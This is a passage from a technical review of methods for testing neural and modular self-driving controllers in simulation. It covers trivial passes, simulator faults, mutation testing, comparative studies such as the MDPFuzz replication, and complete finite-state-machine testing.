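1 − (90 / 100)² = 19%

A car that ignores the main road therefore passes 81% of the tests. If the tester draws the distances from 0 to 200 metres instead, the same car passes about 90%, because more of the tests are trivial.

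Li and colleagues describe a car that approaches a green light and can cross the junction without changing speed. The run looks the same whether the car has recognised the light or ignores traffic lights. They argue that a good test case should force the vehicle under test to change its behaviour in a way the tester can observe.

A tester can find the trivial cases by running the whole suite with a blind controller that follows its route and never reacts to anyone. Suppose the blind controller passes 81 of 100 tests and the real one passes 90. Only the 19 tests that the blind controller failed required a reaction. If all ten of the real controller's failures were among those 19, it failed more than half of the tests that required a reaction, despite its overall score of 90%.

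A car can also pass a test because another driver avoids the collision. In the InterFuser merge tests, an autopilot drove the arriving car and could brake. If the oracle checks only for collisions, a merge that forces the other car into an emergency stop counts as a pass. Scripted vehicles that never brake would expose the unsafe merge, but they can also cause false rejections by not braking when they should. To avoid both errors, the oracle has to check how hard the other car had to brake and who had priority.

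### Faults in the test bench

The simulator can produce a wrong verdict. The InterFuser tests showed that a controller in CARLA can pass one run of a test case and fail the next. If a test case fails 30% of the time, a single run misses the failure 70% of the time, and five runs all miss it 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A search also keeps every failure it finds, including rare ones that nobody can reproduce. If an engineer changes the controller and the test then passes, the engineer can't tell whether the change worked.

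In a modular system, testers can avoid some of this variation by testing one module alone. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracted tests of the planning module from full simulations. These smaller tests detected the same 658 collision failures every time and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%. An end-to-end network has no separate planning module to extract, and replaying recorded sensor data to it breaks the closed loop, because its actions no longer affect what it senses next.

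Some simulators also fail to report collisions. *ICSFuzz* (2024) presents a tool that looks for such cases. It starts with a crash that the simulator reports and changes it step by step until the simulator no longer reports it, even though the vehicles still collide. Every unreported crash is a false acceptance, and it can also cause a search to treat the test case as harmless and move on.

Unrealistic physics in a simulator can cause false rejections. The DoppelTest paper describes a simulator in which a scripted vehicle told to speed up from 5 to 10 metres per second did so instantly. No real car can do this, so a controller that reasonably assumes normal acceleration may misjudge the vehicle's motion and fail the test.

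#### One wrong prediction and a whole drive

Many tests of steering networks, including DeepTest's, check single images without feeding the network's output back into the vehicle's motion. Whether a wrong steering angle matters depends on how long the error lasts, which these tests don't measure.

Take a car with 2.7 metres between its axles, driving at 10 metres per second. If the network steers 5 degrees too far, the car turns at

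(10 / 2.7) × tan 5° ≈ 0.32 radians per second

or about 19 degrees per second. If the error lasts for one image and the network produces ten steering angles per second, the car's heading changes by less than 2 degrees. Even if the network then takes half a second to correct it, the car drifts sideways by only about 16 centimetres. An error lasting a full second moves it about 1.6 metres. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide has only 0.85 metres to spare on each side.

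A single wrong steering angle is often harmless. Errors caused by fog or low sun are more worrying, because the next images will probably contain the same fog or sun. Tests on single images can't distinguish isolated errors from those likely to persist, and they also miss small errors that add up. A steering error of half a degree might be within the tolerance on every image, but it would take the car out of its lane in a little over two seconds if the network didn't correct it.

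#### From the simulator to the road

A closed loop in a simulator is only as good as the simulated car. Suppose the simulated tyres let a car brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the real road is wet and allows only 5. From 15 metres per second, the stopping distances are

15² / (2 × 8) ≈ 14 metres and 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres

When an obstacle is 18 metres ahead, the car stops in time in the simulator, which overestimates grip, but crashes on the road. A simulator that underestimates grip would make a test the car could pass look impossible. A neural network may also react differently to computer-generated images than to real ones.

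One precaution is to use more than one simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) proposes testing driving systems with a pair, which it calls digital siblings. If a controller fails the same test in both, a quirk of one simulator is less likely to be the cause. If the results differ, the tester knows which runs to examine. But both simulators can still give the same wrong result if they share a flaw.

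*SimFusion* (November 2026) applies multi-fidelity simulation to automated driving. Multi-fidelity methods combine fast, simple simulators with slow, detailed ones. A tester can try many cases in the simple simulator and repeat the important ones in the detailed one. This saves the most time when the two simulators usually agree. If the simple simulator wrongly passes a dangerous case, the tester may never run that case in the detailed one.

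### Rules for spurious failures

Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023), in *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, look for groups of test cases that the system should not be expected to pass. One of their examples is an aircraft autopilot that must reach a chosen altitude within 500 seconds. Random tests produced both passes and failures, and a rule-learning program found a simple condition for some of the failures:

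if the pitch control stays at −28 or below and the throttle at 0.1 or below for the first 300 seconds, the test fails

In these tests, the aircraft's nose points down and the engine has almost no power. The researchers checked the aircraft's handbook, which confirms that the pilot has to raise the throttle and that the nose must not point down during a climb. The failures are therefore spurious, and a tester can exclude this range from later tests.

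Learning such rules takes many labelled tests, and each simulation can be slow. The researchers first run a set of test cases and train several surrogate models to predict how clearly a test passes or fails. For each new test, they use the surrogate that has been most accurate so far. If the predicted verdict would hold allowing for the surrogate's usual error, they accept it without running the simulation. Otherwise they run the test and use the result to improve the surrogates. The rules predicted passes and failures with an average accuracy of 83%. They correctly predicted 88% of the failures, but 28% of the tests they predicted to fail actually passed, so excluding everything a rule covers would also discard useful tests.

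The rules describe when a system fails but not whether the failure is excusable. For InterFuser, the same method might produce the rule "if the gap is between 6 and 9 metres, the test fails". That rule would accurately describe a real fault, and a tester who excluded the range as spurious would hide the controller's most dangerous behaviour. Someone who knows what the system should be able to do has to review every rule.

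### Checking failures against a planner

A planner can show whether a test was possible to pass. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, which gives each task to both the controller and a search-based planner. When the controller fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the controller if the planner finds a safe solution, and to the task if it finds none.

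AIProbe first varies the surroundings and the task. It divides each setting's range into equal sections and draws a value from every section, which spreads the tests more evenly than ordinary random sampling. The planner then tries sequences of actions in the simulator and backtracks when it reaches an unsafe state. The planner doesn't use the controller's model or reward, so it doesn't inherit the controller's mistakes.

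The clearest result comes from a grid world in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent failed about 6,815 of 10,000 tasks and solved the rest. The planner found no safe route in any of the failed tasks, so the 68% failure rate does not reflect mistakes by the agent.

The method is harder to apply to traffic. A planner that finds no solution within its time limit may have missed one, and AIProbe allows up to 1.5 hours per test case. The planner can also replay a situation, so it may find that the car should brake two seconds before a scripted vehicle swerves. A real controller cannot know about the swerve in advance, so AIProbe would unfairly count the failure against it. A fair planner for driving would have to choose its actions using only the information available to the car at the time.

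### Planted faults as a yardstick

Mutation testing measures a test suite by deliberately damaging the system. In ordinary software, a tester makes many copies of a program and puts one small fault into each, for instance by changing "greater than" to "less than". Each faulty copy is a mutant. The result is

mutation score = mutants that the suite detects / all mutants that behave differently from the original

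Changing one weight in a neural policy often has little effect, so researchers usually plant faults in the training instead. Mehta and colleagues tested AIProbe this way, removing important information from the agent's inputs, leaving something out of its reward, or both. The table shows average results over ten repetitions. The agents are the lava agent, a team of three agents that must spread out without colliding, a bird in a video game, and the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

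| Task | Possible tasks | Failed by original | Failed with missing inputs | Failed with incomplete reward | Failed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 3,185 | 0 | 2,138 | 2,138 | 2,138 |
| Three agents | 9,939 | 98 | 4,688 | 3,373 | 8,998 |
| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 268 | 833 | 776 | 675 |
| ACAS Xu | 9,975 | 263 | 120 | 125 | 96 |

The three lava mutants fail equally often, probably because an agent that can't see lava and one that sees it but doesn't avoid it plan the same route. They should count as one fault. Empty passes are also common, since an agent that ignores lava still solved 1,047 of the 3,185 possible tasks (33%).

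The ACAS Xu row is surprising because the damaged versions (mutants) failed less often than the original, even when they had no information about the distance to the other aircraft. This may not be a real effect, because elsewhere the paper counts only about 54 failures in total for the original, compared with 263 here. But a planted fault can also improve a network by chance, and even two undamaged networks can differ if training starts from different random weights. A fair comparison therefore trains several originals and several copies of each mutant, and counts a mutant as detected only if its results differ from the originals' by more than the originals usually differ from each other.

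Planted faults avoid several problems with raw failure counts. If the original controller reliably passes a test and the mutant, a copy with a planted fault, reliably fails it, then the test can be passed, and passing it requires the ability that the mutant lacks. The tester also knows the cause, so a hundred crashes from one mutant still count as one detected fault.

However, the planted faults have to be subtle enough to separate good suites from poor ones. The lava fault shows up in 67% of the possible tasks, so five random tasks have a 99.6% chance of revealing it, and almost any suite would detect it. A mutant that is harder to detect, for the merge, would drive normally except when the gap is between 6 and 9 metres, when it would pull out.

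## Direct comparisons on the same controller

Failure counts from different studies are hard to compare because the controllers, simulators and definitions of a failure differ. Running several methods on the same controller gives a more reliable comparison, but few studies have done this with neural networks. Most of those leave out something important, such as a random baseline or a check on which failures are real.

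### Critical tests and long drives

Li and colleagues tested the autopilots InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive with both critical configuration testing and the CARLA Leaderboard. Critical configuration testing places a few vehicles at and around the calculated hardest case. In the Leaderboard, a car drives long routes through simulated towns. Each autopilot made 120 Leaderboard drives across four sets of routes, with a total length of about 125 kilometres.

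Most of the traffic on these routes is random. The Leaderboard places 100 to 200 other vehicles at random positions, all standing still at the start. CARLA's built-in autopilot drives them and picks a random direction at each junction. When the tested car reaches certain points, the Leaderboard also stages one of ten dangerous situations taken from a US classification of how crashes begin.

| Situation | Number on the 120 routes | Safe response always possible? |
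|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 6 | Yes |
| Slow vehicle ahead, lane change needed | 3 | Yes |
| Stationary vehicle ahead, oncoming traffic | 0 | Yes |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 80 | Yes |
| Junction without traffic lights | 184 | Yes |
| Damaged road surface | 404 | Uncertain |
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 319 | Uncertain |
| Cyclist crosses after a junction | 126 | Uncertain |
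| Cross traffic runs a red light | 253 | Uncertain |
| Right turn while cross traffic also has a green light | 125 | Uncertain |

The last column is Li and colleagues' own classification. Only 273 of the 1,500 situations (18%) are potentially safe by design. In the others, the Leaderboard does not check whether the car could have avoided an accident.

The score for a route is

score = share of the route completed × penalty factor

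The penalty factor starts at 1. Each accident with a pedestrian multiplies it by 0.5, each accident with a vehicle by 0.6 and each accident with a fixed object by 0.65. Running a red light multiplies it by 0.7, and running a stop sign by 0.8. A car that completes 90% of the route, has one accident with another vehicle and runs two red lights scores 90 × 0.6 × 0.7² ≈ 26 points out of 100. Without the accident, it would have scored 44. The penalty is the same if the other vehicle ran into the car.

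Li and colleagues checked the accidents in ordinary traffic by hand and found 104 distinct ones. Background vehicles caused 25 (24%). The last column below includes only the other 79, for which the tested car was at fault.

| Autopilot | Town05 Long | Longest6 | NEAT | Langauto | Accidents it caused in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 57.6 | 55.8 | 79.5 | 76.9 | 14 |
| Transfuser | 49.1 | 51.2 | 76.1 | 73.7 | 37 |
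| MILE | 10.0 | 19.3 | 65.9 | 57.0 | 14 |
| LMDrive | 27.1 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 31.3 | 14 |

Transfuser has the second-best score on every set of routes, although it caused almost half of these accidents. LMDrive's 14 accidents make it look safer than it is, because it often took a wrong turn and completed only 24% of the Longest6 routes on average.

The Leaderboard recorded no accidents at merges for InterFuser, Transfuser or LMDrive, and none at priority junctions for InterFuser or LMDrive. The critical tests produced accidents with all four autopilots at both merges and priority junctions. Random traffic can easily miss InterFuser's crashes at merges, because a randomly placed car will rarely arrive at a gap of around 7.5 metres.

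The long drives exposed simpler faults that the critical tests had missed. LMDrive ran 2.89 red lights per kilometre on the NEAT routes, and Transfuser ran 1.54 stop signs per kilometre on Town05 Long. On Longest6, Transfuser caused 15 accidents while following another vehicle. InterFuser often stopped for a red light in the middle of the road instead of at the junction entrance, then waited through several light cycles. It ran out of time on 31 of the 120 routes.

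MILE had 137 accidents in the 445 situations with a pedestrian or cyclist. Li and colleagues warn that these scripted road users move at constant speed and can run into the side of the car. But InterFuser had only 10 accidents in situations of this kind on the same routes, so unavoidable collisions are unlikely to explain all of MILE's accidents.

This comparison shows that the two methods find different faults, but not which finds more for the same effort. The methods had no common budget, and Li and colleagues developed one of them themselves.

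### A search with and without coverage

MDPFuzz, which Pang and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests policies trained by reinforcement learning. It searches for failures and also favours runs that differ from earlier ones. To measure the difference, it fits two statistical models to the states the policy has already passed through. Each is a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of bell-shaped curves that is high where many earlier states lie and low elsewhere. One model covers single states, and the other covers pairs of successive states. The density of a run with states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

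density = p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁) / p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂) / p(s₁) × …

Each fraction measures how usual the step from one state to the next is, so a low density indicates an unfamiliar run.

MDPFuzz keeps a pool of test cases and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a test case from the pool, preferring those with high sensitivity, which means that a small change in the starting state has a large effect on the policy's total reward. If three test cases have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1, their chances are 60%, 30% and 10%.
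2. It changes the test case slightly and runs it.
3. It adds the new test case to the pool if the reward fell or if the density is below a threshold.

Without the density condition, MDPFuzz is an ordinary search for low rewards, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of coverage guidance. Pang and colleagues ran each version for 12 hours on four tasks and found more failures with the guidance.

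Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, checked this result and found serious bugs in the original program. In a task where several agents cooperate, for example, the program stored the final state of each run in the pool instead of the starting state, so new tests began where an earlier run had ended. After Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bugs, the version without coverage guidance found more failures on three of the four tasks, the exception being a driving task in CARLA.

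They then rewrote MDPFuzz from its published description and added a random testing baseline and three tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and driving a taxi on a grid. Each method had a budget of 5,000 tests, and they repeated each experiment five times, or three times for CARLA.

The version without coverage guidance found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on all seven tasks. It found 33% more in CARLA and 175% more on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Coverage guidance more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA, where the simulation itself takes much longer.

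Badly chosen settings are unlikely to explain the result. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three density thresholds and 20 combinations of the other two settings, and none made the guidance worthwhile. They observed that most densities were either close to zero or extremely large, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. One would expect such extremes from multiplying hundreds of fractions. If every fraction in a 400-step run is 1.1, the product is about 4 × 10¹⁶, and if every fraction is 0.9, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

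Both versions found more failures than random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the spacecraft task, all three methods did equally well. Only about 0.5% of its starting conditions lead to a failure, but these cluster in certain regions, so a search could in principle have exploited the clustering. In CARLA and the cooperation task, random testing seemed to find more varied failures, while the searches concentrated on a few clusters.

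Lin and colleagues, by contrast, found that MDPFuzz needed far more tests than random testing to find the first failure of a pole-balancing controller. The two results are compatible because Mazouni and Gotlieb counted all the failures in 5,000 tests, and once a search finds one failure, it can quickly find more by varying the test that caused it. The two studies also tested different controllers.

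The replication is strong evidence against this way of measuring coverage. It does not rule out other measures, such as PhysCov's description of obstacles within the car's reach, which nobody has tested in the same way.

### Combinations of image changes against DeepTest

DeepTest alters camera images to activate more neurons in a steering network. In *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues asked whether systematic combinations of image changes could do this better. Two of the researchers work at NIST, which promotes combinatorial testing.

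The researchers started with 19 road images and chose suitable changes for each, such as blurring or rotation. For each image, they generated a test suite covering every pair of settings for these changes. This usually produced many more images than DeepTest, so they drew random subsets of the same size as DeepTest's suites and repeated the draw five times.

On the Rambo network, the combinations activated more neurons than DeepTest for 18 of the 19 images. On the image-processing part of Chauffeur, they activated more for all 19, though the difference was small for three.

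These results are weaker evidence for combinatorial testing than they appear. Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared their combinations with a simpler version of DeepTest that does not combine changes. They left out DeepTest's guided search, which does combine them, because it can produce images that could never occur in reality. The gain may therefore come just from applying several changes to one image. A comparison with random combinations would have tested this, but they left comparison with random testing for later work. Drawing subsets also removes the guarantee that every pair of settings occurs.

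The study measured only neuron coverage and did not count wrong steering angles. Neuron coverage is a poor guide to faults, so the results give little information about which method finds more of them.

### Six road generators on one neural driver

A 2023 competition provides better evidence because it counted failures in a closed loop. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023) reports how six tools tested DAVE-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. Each tool had to design two-lane roads on which the car would leave its lane. The car drove at up to 25 km/h, and a test failed if more than about 10% of the car was outside the lane. Each tool had three hours per run, including the simulations. The table gives averages over five runs.

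| Tool | How it chooses roads | Roads generated | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | Combinations of lengths and curvatures | 134 | 6.0 |
| RIGAA | Reinforcement learning and evolutionary search | 184 | 4.2 |
| RoadSign | Search for several risky road features | 104 | 2.4 |
| EvoMBT | Coverage of a state-machine model | 161 | 1.4 |
| WOGAN | Generative neural network | 530 | 0.4 |
| Spirale | Search | 232 | 0.2 |

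CRAG, the combinatorial tool, found about four times as many failures as EvoMBT, which is designed to cover a model of possible roads. WOGAN generated the most roads by far, but almost half were invalid, for example because they crossed themselves.

Only one or two tools represent each approach, so the ranking may reflect how well the teams built their tools rather than the approach itself. For example, CRAG describes a road by its curvature, which may help it produce difficult bends however it combines them. The failure counts are also small, at 30 for CRAG and 7 for EvoMBT over all five runs. Without a random baseline, we can't tell how much any of the tools improved on random generation.

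The ranking also changed with the controller. The competition ran the tools on BeamNG.AI, a conventional driver that knows the shape of the whole road in advance. CRAG and RIGAA again came first and second, but WOGAN rose from fifth to third, with an average of 22.8 failures. The competition also scored how varied the failures were, but the published scores for the two drivers appear to have been swapped, since WOGAN has a good score on DAVE-2, where it found hardly any failures.

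Later self-driving competitions measured how well tools select or order existing tests, not how well they generate new ones. In the *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025), five tools selected tests from 36 existing suites. In *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026), tools had to order existing tests so that failures would appear early. The only entry scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.50 for a random order, and cut the simulation time before the first failure by 62%. But the averages leave out the 35,659 of 41,600 suites for which it failed to produce an order.

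### Drones and informed random testing

Recent drone competitions compare test generators, although the drone uses a conventional path planner instead of a neural network. They are still useful because they show how much a random generator's results can depend on the information built into it. The tools place box-shaped obstacles along a route, and a test counts as critical if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle.

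The 2025 winner was a random generator, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025). Its developers built in a good deal of expert knowledge. It places one obstacle in the drone's path and a second at right angles to it, so the drone must fly an S-shaped curve. The sizes, angles and positions are partly random, and a fast, simplified simulator discards unpromising tests. *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation* (Shrinah and Bennett, 2025) reports that the winner's failure scores over three routes totalled 17.26, compared with 13.04 for the runner-up.

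Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, replaced the simplified simulator with a small neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to an obstacle. Of 900 simulations chosen this way, 375 (42%) were critical, compared with 265 of 2,716 random tests (about 10%) from a generator with similar built-in knowledge.

But those 2,716 random tests supplied the network's training data, so the new method used 3,616 simulations in total. At the random generator's hit rate, the same number of random tests would have found about 353 critical cases, slightly fewer than 375. Reusing the network for many routes, as the researchers intended, would therefore save many more simulations. The comparison is also imperfect because the random tests all used one simple route, while the 900 tests used three others.

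Shrinah and colleagues also scored their method under the 2026 competition rules. Of the four tools, it produced the most varied obstacle layouts on all three routes, but it ranked third or fourth for variety of flight paths. A test suite can therefore cover many different inputs while producing rather similar behaviour.

### Where the costs arise

None of these comparisons reports the total cost of a method. They do show which parts of the work are expensive.

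Most of the human work of writing rules comes before the first test. Some of that work can be reused for a new controller. The conditions for a safe merge stay the same, but someone has to measure the new controller's braking and acceleration.

Shrinah and Bennett estimate that 1,000 detailed drone simulations take about 100 hours, or six minutes each. The simplified simulator takes 1.5 hours for the same number, and a neural network trained to imitate it takes 65 seconds. In the 2023 road competition, CRAG had time for about one test every 80 seconds over three hours. On the Leaderboard routes, InterFuser would need almost seven hours of simulated driving to cover the 125 kilometres, even at top speed throughout.

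Measuring neuron coverage requires access to the network and a program that records its neurons' outputs. MDPFuzz measures coverage using only the states the system passes through, but its density calculation can take longer than the test itself. This matters less with a slow simulator, because a one-second calculation doubles the time for a one-second test but adds only 1% to a 100-second test.

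Two members of Lu's team needed three days to decide who had caused the 211 accidents that two search tools had produced in 48 hours. Counting only working hours, people spent about as much time sorting the accidents as the computer spent finding them. Critical configuration testing avoids much of this work because the tested autopilot drives every moving car and always has a safe response, though duplicates still need sorting.

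### What a carmaker could use

In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 practitioners at one car company which research they could use. A smaller group first rated 12 open questions. The two rated highest were how end-to-end systems change testing and how to argue that the testing of such systems is complete. The researchers then searched 1,389 papers and found 17 on these questions. Sixteen proposed ways to generate dangerous situations, and only one dealt with completeness.

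The practitioners considered critical configuration testing highly valuable and close to their own work. They said that differences between systems are clearest near the limits of what is safe, such as when only emergency braking can avoid a collision.

The practitioners were more doubtful about tools that need full control of the simulator. AutoFuzz, for example, searches for traffic violations by changing many features of a scene. They found it promising, but many of their scenarios are recordings of real drives that they cannot freely change. They also criticised methods with many separate components, which are difficult to fit into existing test software.

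Realism was another common concern. The practitioners questioned tests that change individual pixels, because a real camera might never produce the resulting images. But they took seriously an attack that used patterns on a pedestrian's T-shirt, since they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss pedestrians. Tuncali and colleagues' white-trousers example is therefore close to a problem carmakers encounter in practice.

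The practitioners were interested in a method that generates plausible variations of situations from real driving data. It did not resolve their main questions, including what level of coverage to aim for and how that level relates to safety. They also wanted a common framework for comparing test methods.

These opinions come from practitioners at one company who saw short presentations but did not try the tools. They are good evidence of what makes a method hard to adopt, but weak evidence of how many faults it would find.

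### The methods on the three yardsticks

"No evidence" in the table means that none of the comparisons measured this on a neural controller.

| Method | Completeness | Cost | Real failures revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests from traffic law | TARGET could stage 54 of 98 handbook rules | Hours of human work: no evidence | Violations in neural drivers, but no evidence of an advantage over other methods |
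| Falsification of formal requirements | Synthify broke 25% to 100% of the conditions, depending on the system | Many simulations; a simple formula can replace most calls to the network | Violations in all eight small controllers, which were already known to fail |
| Critical configuration testing | Four traffic situations, without pedestrians or cyclists | About 800 runs for one merge at one speed; hours of preparation: no evidence | Merge and junction accidents that the Leaderboard missed |
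| Neuron coverage | Share of neurons, with no clear link to road situations | Access to the network and extra computing | No evidence that it helps in a closed loop |
| Combinations of conditions | Every pair or triple of the listed values | 24 tests cover all pairs of ten four-valued conditions | Most failures of six tools on DAVE-2; advantage over random testing: no evidence |
| Coverage of visited states (MDPFuzz) | No evidence, because density gives no total to cover | More than doubled the running time on six of seven tasks | In the rewritten version, never more than the same search without coverage; in the repaired original program, more only in CARLA |
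| Search for low rewards | No evidence, because the search measures no coverage | Many simulations, plus sorting of duplicates | More failures than random testing on six of seven tasks |
| Random tests and random traffic | A statistical limit on the failure rate, but no measured coverage | Little preparation, but many runs for rare failures | Sometimes more varied than the failures from a search; random traffic missed most merge accidents |

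## What a passed test suite shows

A controller that passes every test in a suite may still fail on an untested case, but for a finite state machine, a finite suite can prove that no failures remain. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states and responds to each input with an output and a change of state. The proof needs assumptions that neural controllers do not meet, but it shows what a tester must know about a controller before drawing conclusions about untested cases.

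### Complete tests for a turnstile

Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, use a turnstile as an example. It has two states and two inputs:

| State | Someone inserts a coin | Someone pushes the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | No response, becomes unlocked | Bar stays locked |
| Unlocked | No response, stays unlocked | One person passes, becomes locked |

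A tester who cannot look inside a turnstile wants to know whether it behaves like this. A test suite is complete if every correct turnstile passes it and every faulty one fails at least one test. No finite suite is complete for all possible faults. If the longest test has ten inputs, a turnstile that jams only at the eleventh will pass. But such a turnstile needs extra states to count the inputs, so the tester can exclude it by assuming a maximum number of states, m. An m-complete suite detects every faulty turnstile with at most m states.

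*Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* gives a standard way to build one, the W-method. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) writes it as three parts that follow one another:

tests = (inputs that reach each state) · (every input sequence of length 0 to k + 1) · (inputs that tell the states apart)

Here k is the number of extra states that the tester allows for, so k = m − 2 for the turnstile. The locked state needs no input to reach, and one coin reaches the unlocked state. A push tells the two apart, because only an unlocked turnstile lets a person through. With m = 2, and without tests that only repeat the beginning of a longer one, three tests remain:

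- push, push (the bar should stay locked both times);
- coin, coin, push (one person should get through);
- coin, push, push (one person should get through, then the bar should be locked).

If a turnstile has at most two states, these tests determine everything it can do. Pushing the bar has a different result before and after a coin is inserted, so there must be two states. The remaining inputs show that pushing a locked bar leaves it locked, that a second coin changes nothing, and that the bar locks again after each person passes.

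A third state is enough to hide a fault. Suppose a turnstile lets one person through and then never opens again. It passes all three tests, and only a longer sequence such as coin, push, coin, push exposes the fault. The W-method includes this sequence when m = 3, but then needs six tests. Each further state doubles the number, so k extra states require 3 · 2^k tests, which is 3,072 for ten extra states and about 3.1 million for twenty.

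Vaandrager and Melse show that some of these suites detect more faulty machines than their designers had proved. The W-method with k = 1, for example, also detects faulty turnstiles with more than three states if every state is at most one input away from a state that the opening inputs reach. A tester can therefore assume a limit on this distance instead of on the number of states. For a model of an internet server with 55 states and 13 inputs, allowing two further inputs covers faulty versions with up to 9,309 states. Not every method gives this stronger guarantee. A newer one produces only five tests for the turnstile with m = 3, and Vaandrager and Melse describe a faulty machine with five states that passes them all.

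### Why no useful limit exists for a neural controller

Even for ordinary software, testers can rarely justify a small m, because one more yes/no variable can double the number of states. A controller that stores a single 32-bit number can have 4.3 billion states. Some steering networks store far more. One part of Chauffeur, for instance, combines information from 100 successive images.

Other networks have no memory and respond only to the current input. The number of possible inputs makes the W-method impractical for these networks, because it tries every input in every state and nobody can test every camera image.

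For conventional programs, one test input can stand for many. *Testing and Learning Symbolic Finite State Machines* (Huang and Peleska, 2026) gives an example of a machine that accepts any whole number. The machine chooses its next step by conditions such as whether the number is positive or even, and calculates its output with one of five formulas. The inputs −11, −2, 7 and 14 can represent all whole numbers because they cover every possible combination of the conditions and give a different result for each formula.

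This works only because the tester knows every condition and formula the program might use, for example from analysing its source code. No line of InterFuser's code sets the gap at which the network makes the car pull out. A network of 100 units, each either on or off, could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations, each with its own formula, although many may never occur.

Two further assumptions are hard to meet. The tester must be able to reset the system reliably, and the system must then respond to the same inputs in the same way, which CARLA does not guarantee. The tester also needs a reference model that gives the correct response to every input, and nobody has such a model for driving from camera images.

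### Testing a supervisor instead

A tester can still apply complete tests to a small, conventional program that supervises a more complicated system. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021) do this in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* for a work cell where a person and a robot share a spot welder. The supervisor monitors three dangers, such as the person being near the welder while it is running. Each danger is inactive, active or mitigated, so there are at most 3³ = 27 combinations. When a danger becomes active, the supervisor takes a countermeasure and later lets the work resume.

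The process begins with a model of the people, the robot and the other equipment, including how likely they are to do certain things. A program uses the model to work out how the supervisor should act to keep the risk of an accident below a chosen limit. It then produces the supervisor's code and a small state machine that serves as the reference. A test generator builds a complete test suite from the reference.

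The researchers can determine m from the supervisor's source code instead of guessing it. They check that the code has the same number of states and the same conditions as the reference. If it does, and it passes the suite, it provably responds like the reference to every possible sequence of inputs. To check that the program running the tests doesn't mask errors, they also plant small faults in the code and confirm that the suite detects each one that changes the behaviour.

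The work cell has no neural network, but Gleirscher and Peleska also intend the method for autonomous driving, and a similar supervisor could monitor a learned controller. The supervisor could hold the car back at a merge unless the measured gap to the arriving car is at least 10 metres. This rule could have prevented InterFuser's crashes at 7.5 metres and still allowed its safe merges at 10 metres. Passing a complete suite could prove that the code always applies the rule.

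A passed test suite does not prove that the controller's sensor readings are correct. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) describes a controller for an autonomous freight train that must brake when a sensor reports an obstacle. Complete tests can prove that the controller brakes after every such report, but not that the sensor reports every obstacle. If a neural network detects the obstacles, the proof does not cover the network, which is the part most in need of testing. Eder and colleagues therefore propose complete tests for individual modules, followed by scenario tests of the whole train, some on the real train and the rest in simulation.

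The proof also doesn't establish that the reference is right. If 10 metres is too short on a wet road, code that matches the reference will still apply the wrong rule every time. InterFuser has a hand-written module that adjusts its speed for nearby vehicles, and it still crashed, so a conventional safety layer is not enough.

Complete testing takes less effort when it only has to prove that a system meets its safety requirements. In *Complete Requirements-based Testing with Finite State Machines*, Huang and Peleska (2021) give the example of a train that exceeds its speed limit. The controller should apply the normal brakes, but applying the emergency brakes is also safe, if less comfortable. Accepting such safe deviations reduced the testing effort by 20% to 60% compared with proving that the system behaves exactly like the reference model. A pass still proves that the system meets the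 safety requirement, but a failure may come from a difference unrelated to safety.

### Does passing a hard test imply passing easier ones?

Engineers often test a system under the worst conditions and assume that it will cope with milder ones. For instance, a computer that responds in time under its maximum load should also do so under a lighter one. Critical configuration testing could use the same reasoning. If a controller passes the hardest merge it should be able to handle, a tester would like to conclude that it passes the easier ones too.

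Li and colleagues call a controller rational if this conclusion is correct. Suppose the ego vehicle always starts at the same place and speed. If a is the gap to the arriving vehicle and f is the distance to the front vehicle, rationality means

pass at (a, f) ⇒ pass at (a′, f′) whenever a′ ≥ a and f′ ≥ f

For a rational controller, a few tests around the calculated hardest case could replace the grid of about 160 test cases for one merge. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues report how often the eight autopilots broke this condition by failing a test after passing a harder one:

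| Situation | Autopilot | Share of all test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | InterFuser (neural) | 1.7% |
| Merge | Transfuser (neural) | 4.2% |
| Merge | LMDrive (neural) | 4.9% |
| Lane change | InterFuser (neural) | 3.8% |
| Lane change | Apollo (modular) | 3.9% |
| Junction with traffic lights | MILE (neural) | 7.3% |

All four neural autopilots appear in the table, but only one of the four modular ones does. This is weak evidence that modular designs are more rational, because the two groups ran under different conditions. Only the neural autopilots used sensor data that can vary between runs, which may explain some of their failures. Also, an autopilot that never changes lanes can't complete a harder lane change and then fail an easier one.

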